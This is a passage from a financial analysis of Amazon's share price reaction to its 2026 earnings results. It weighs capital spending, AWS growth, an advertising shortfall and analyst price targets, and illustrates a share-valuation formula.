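| AWS growth | 37%, up from 28% | 39.3%, against 38.2% expected |
| Advertising growth | 26% | 12%, below forecasts |
| Amazon's forecast of next-quarter operating income | $22.5bn to $26.5bn, against $25.4bn expected | $28.5bn to $33.5bn, below forecasts |

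Amazon's July guidance for next-quarter sales and operating income was also lower than analysts wanted (D'Innocenzio and S&P Global, 2026), but that was not enough to make the shares fall sharply. The clearest advantage of the July report was AWS, whose growth rate had jumped by nine percentage points in one quarter. In October, AWS growth rose by about two points and beat forecasts by one.

In February, Amazon announced its first spending plan for 2026, of about $200 billion. Analysts had expected about $147 billion, and the shares fell more than 11% (Columbia Gorge News, 2026). AWS's 24% growth in the latest quarter had beaten forecasts (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the spending plan exceeded expectations by about $53 billion, compared with only $14 billion in July.

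All three reactions are consistent with investors comparing unexpected spending with unexpected growth, but the reports differed in at least half a dozen ways, so other explanations also fit. A rough estimate of how much each piece of October's news was worth is more informative.

Amazon spent $96.3 billion on capital projects in the first half of the year. Spreading the rest of its $220 billion plan evenly would have meant spending about $62 billion in each remaining quarter, but it spent $75.9 billion in the third, about $14 billion more. If the plan for the year holds, Amazon spent that $14 billion three months early, and waiting would have saved it less than $0.2 billion at an interest rate of 5.3%. The after-hours fall in the share price cut Amazon's market value of $2.63 trillion by about $189 billion. The unexpectedly high capital spending can explain much of that fall only if investors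 doubted the $220 billion plan or took the extra spending as a warning about 2027.

Jassy told investors on the earnings call that spending would be meaningfully higher in 2027. Companies normally publish their results before the call starts, so the first 5% of the fall probably came before he said this. His comment may have contributed to the rest.

Weak advertising revenue could explain much of Amazon's earnings miss. Advertising brought in $19.64 billion against a forecast of $20.82 billion, according to 정, a shortfall of $1.18 billion. Most of the cost of running the shopping site is the same whether or not it carries adverts, so much of the missing revenue would have been profit. If all of it had been, profit after 25% tax would have been about $0.9 billion higher, or 8 cents a share. Earnings were $1.89 a share, 8 cents below the $1.97 that analysts expected.

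If investors expected the shortfall to recur every quarter, they would cut their estimate of Amazon's yearly profit by about $3.5 billion. At 25 times yearly profit, that cut is worth $89 billion, or nearly half of the after-hours fall. This is an upper estimate, because Amazon would save some costs and the timing of Prime Day distorted the quarter. But analysts already knew about Prime Day, and their forecast still implied growth of about 18%.

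Amazon's fourth-quarter operating income forecast may have mattered less than it seemed to. Its midpoint, $31.0 billion, is about 24% above the result a year earlier. Investors had good reason to treat the forecast as cautious, because Amazon had just beaten the midpoint of its third-quarter forecast by $3.6 billion.

Other companies' share prices give the spending explanation some support. In July, Alphabet's shares fell after it raised its capital spending plan, even though its cloud revenue had grown 82%, while Microsoft's shares rose after it announced no big increase. Amazon's rise after the midterms, on the prospect of less data center building, is also consistent with that explanation. Cramer attributed the rise to the expectation that scarcer data centers would force companies to control their spending, but he thought it would last only a day.

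Over the longer period of October and November together, Amazon's shares gained 3.9%, while Alphabet's lost 14% and Meta's lost 13%. Alphabet and Meta have smaller capital spending plans than Amazon, so investors do not seem to have penalized the company with the largest plan most.

Amazon's spending probably contributed to the after-hours fall, mainly by making investors less tolerant of weak results elsewhere, but it is much less convincing as the only cause. Most of the week's loss came before Amazon reported its results, and little of the after-hours fall remained by Friday's close.

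### What analysts and fund managers argued

Analysts at banks and brokers publish ratings, such as "buy", and price targets, which estimate what a share will be worth, usually in about a year. Those who covered Amazon mostly kept their ratings after the results.

| Firm | Rating | Price target after the results | Above the 30 October close by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | Buy | $348 | 45% |
| Jefferies | Buy | $330 | 37% |
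| Wedbush | Outperform | $298 | 24% |

UBS analyst Stephen Ju had raised his target from $318 to $348 three days before the results, but gave no date for reaching it, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Shares Get $348 UBS Target Ahead of Quarterly Results* (2026). UBS kept that target although it found the sales disappointing, so it evidently thought one weak quarter had not changed Amazon's long-term value. Jefferies also kept its buy rating, although it judged that Amazon had mostly disappointed, according to dpa-AFX's *JEFFERIES stuft AMAZON COM INC auf 'Buy'* (2026).

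Wedbush lowered its price target for Amazon from $310, according to Garza (2026) in *Amazon.com (NASDAQ:AMZN) Stock Gets Price Target Trim from Wedbush*. The cut was just under 4%, a smaller percentage than the shares had lost since 28 October.

Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan made the most detailed argument for buying. He pointed to Amazon's forecast that AWS would grow more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028, and said the return on the capital spending was becoming easier to see. Jassy had given that forecast 11 days earlier, so Anmuth was endorsing it rather than adding new information about demand.

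Most of the doubters were investors and commentators. Joe Tigay, a portfolio manager at Equity Armor Investments, told clients that AI shares were leaving the "hopes and dreams phase" and entering a "show me" phase, KSL reported. He was talking about AI shares in general, but the comment fits Amazon, whose AWS unit beat forecasts without satisfying investors. Cramer said on 3 November that he would rather own smaller data center companies with clean balance sheets than giants issuing debt and shares to stay in the AI race. Amazon sold $13 billion of convertible notes four weeks later.

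In late November, Amazon had 59 buy ratings and no sell ratings, according to *Amazon Has 59 Buy Ratings and Not a Single Sell* (Jadeja, 2026). These ratings are limited evidence of the shares' prospects, because analysts seldom tell clients to sell a large, profitable company, and their employers often want its business when it issues bonds. The shares also fell for three months while analysts were recommending them. The price targets are more useful, because they differ by $50 a share even among these three optimistic analysts.

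### What a share price can show

A price move shows whether news was better or worse than investors had expected, provided that nothing else moved the price at the same time. It does not show which of their expectations changed. For a company whose payments to shareholders grow at a steady rate, a standard formula gives the value of a share:

Value = next year's cash payment ÷ (required return − growth rate)

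Suppose a share will pay $4 next year, the payment will grow 6% a year forever, and investors want a return of 10%. The share is worth $4 ÷ (10% − 6%), or $100. If investors instead expect 5.9% growth, the value falls 2.4% to $97.56. It falls by the same amount if they still expect 6% growth but want a return of 10.1%, perhaps because interest rates have risen. Either of these tiny changes would lower the price by a larger percentage than Amazon's shares fell on 30 October.

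The after-hours fall in Amazon's shares erased $189 billion of market value, equal to 86% of its capital spending plan for 2026. Concern about that spending is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because investors would have had to write off most of the plan even though customers had already reserved most of AWS's larger blocks of capacity for 2027. By the next afternoon, the shares had recovered too much to support such an extreme view.

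Investors sold Amazon shares in February because the $200 billion plan alarmed them. By August, AWS's growth had risen from 24% to 37%, the plan had grown, and the shares had reached a record high. The February sellers had misjudged demand for the next six months, but the record price did not prove the spending sound, because the return on most of the 2026 spending depends on what customers pay in 2027 and later.

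Amazon's share price is a better guide to investors' expectations than a single day's change in it. At $262.48 a share, the company is worth about $2.8 trillion. Its operating income over the year to September was $104 billion, or about $78 billion after tax at 25%. If it paid out $78 billion every year and never grew, investors who want a 10% return would value it at $780 billion. Its stakes in Anthropic and other companies would add to that figure, but well over half of Amazon's market value still depends on its profits growing. Shareholders are therefore relying on the data centers to be profitable, even though the October outflow worried many of them.
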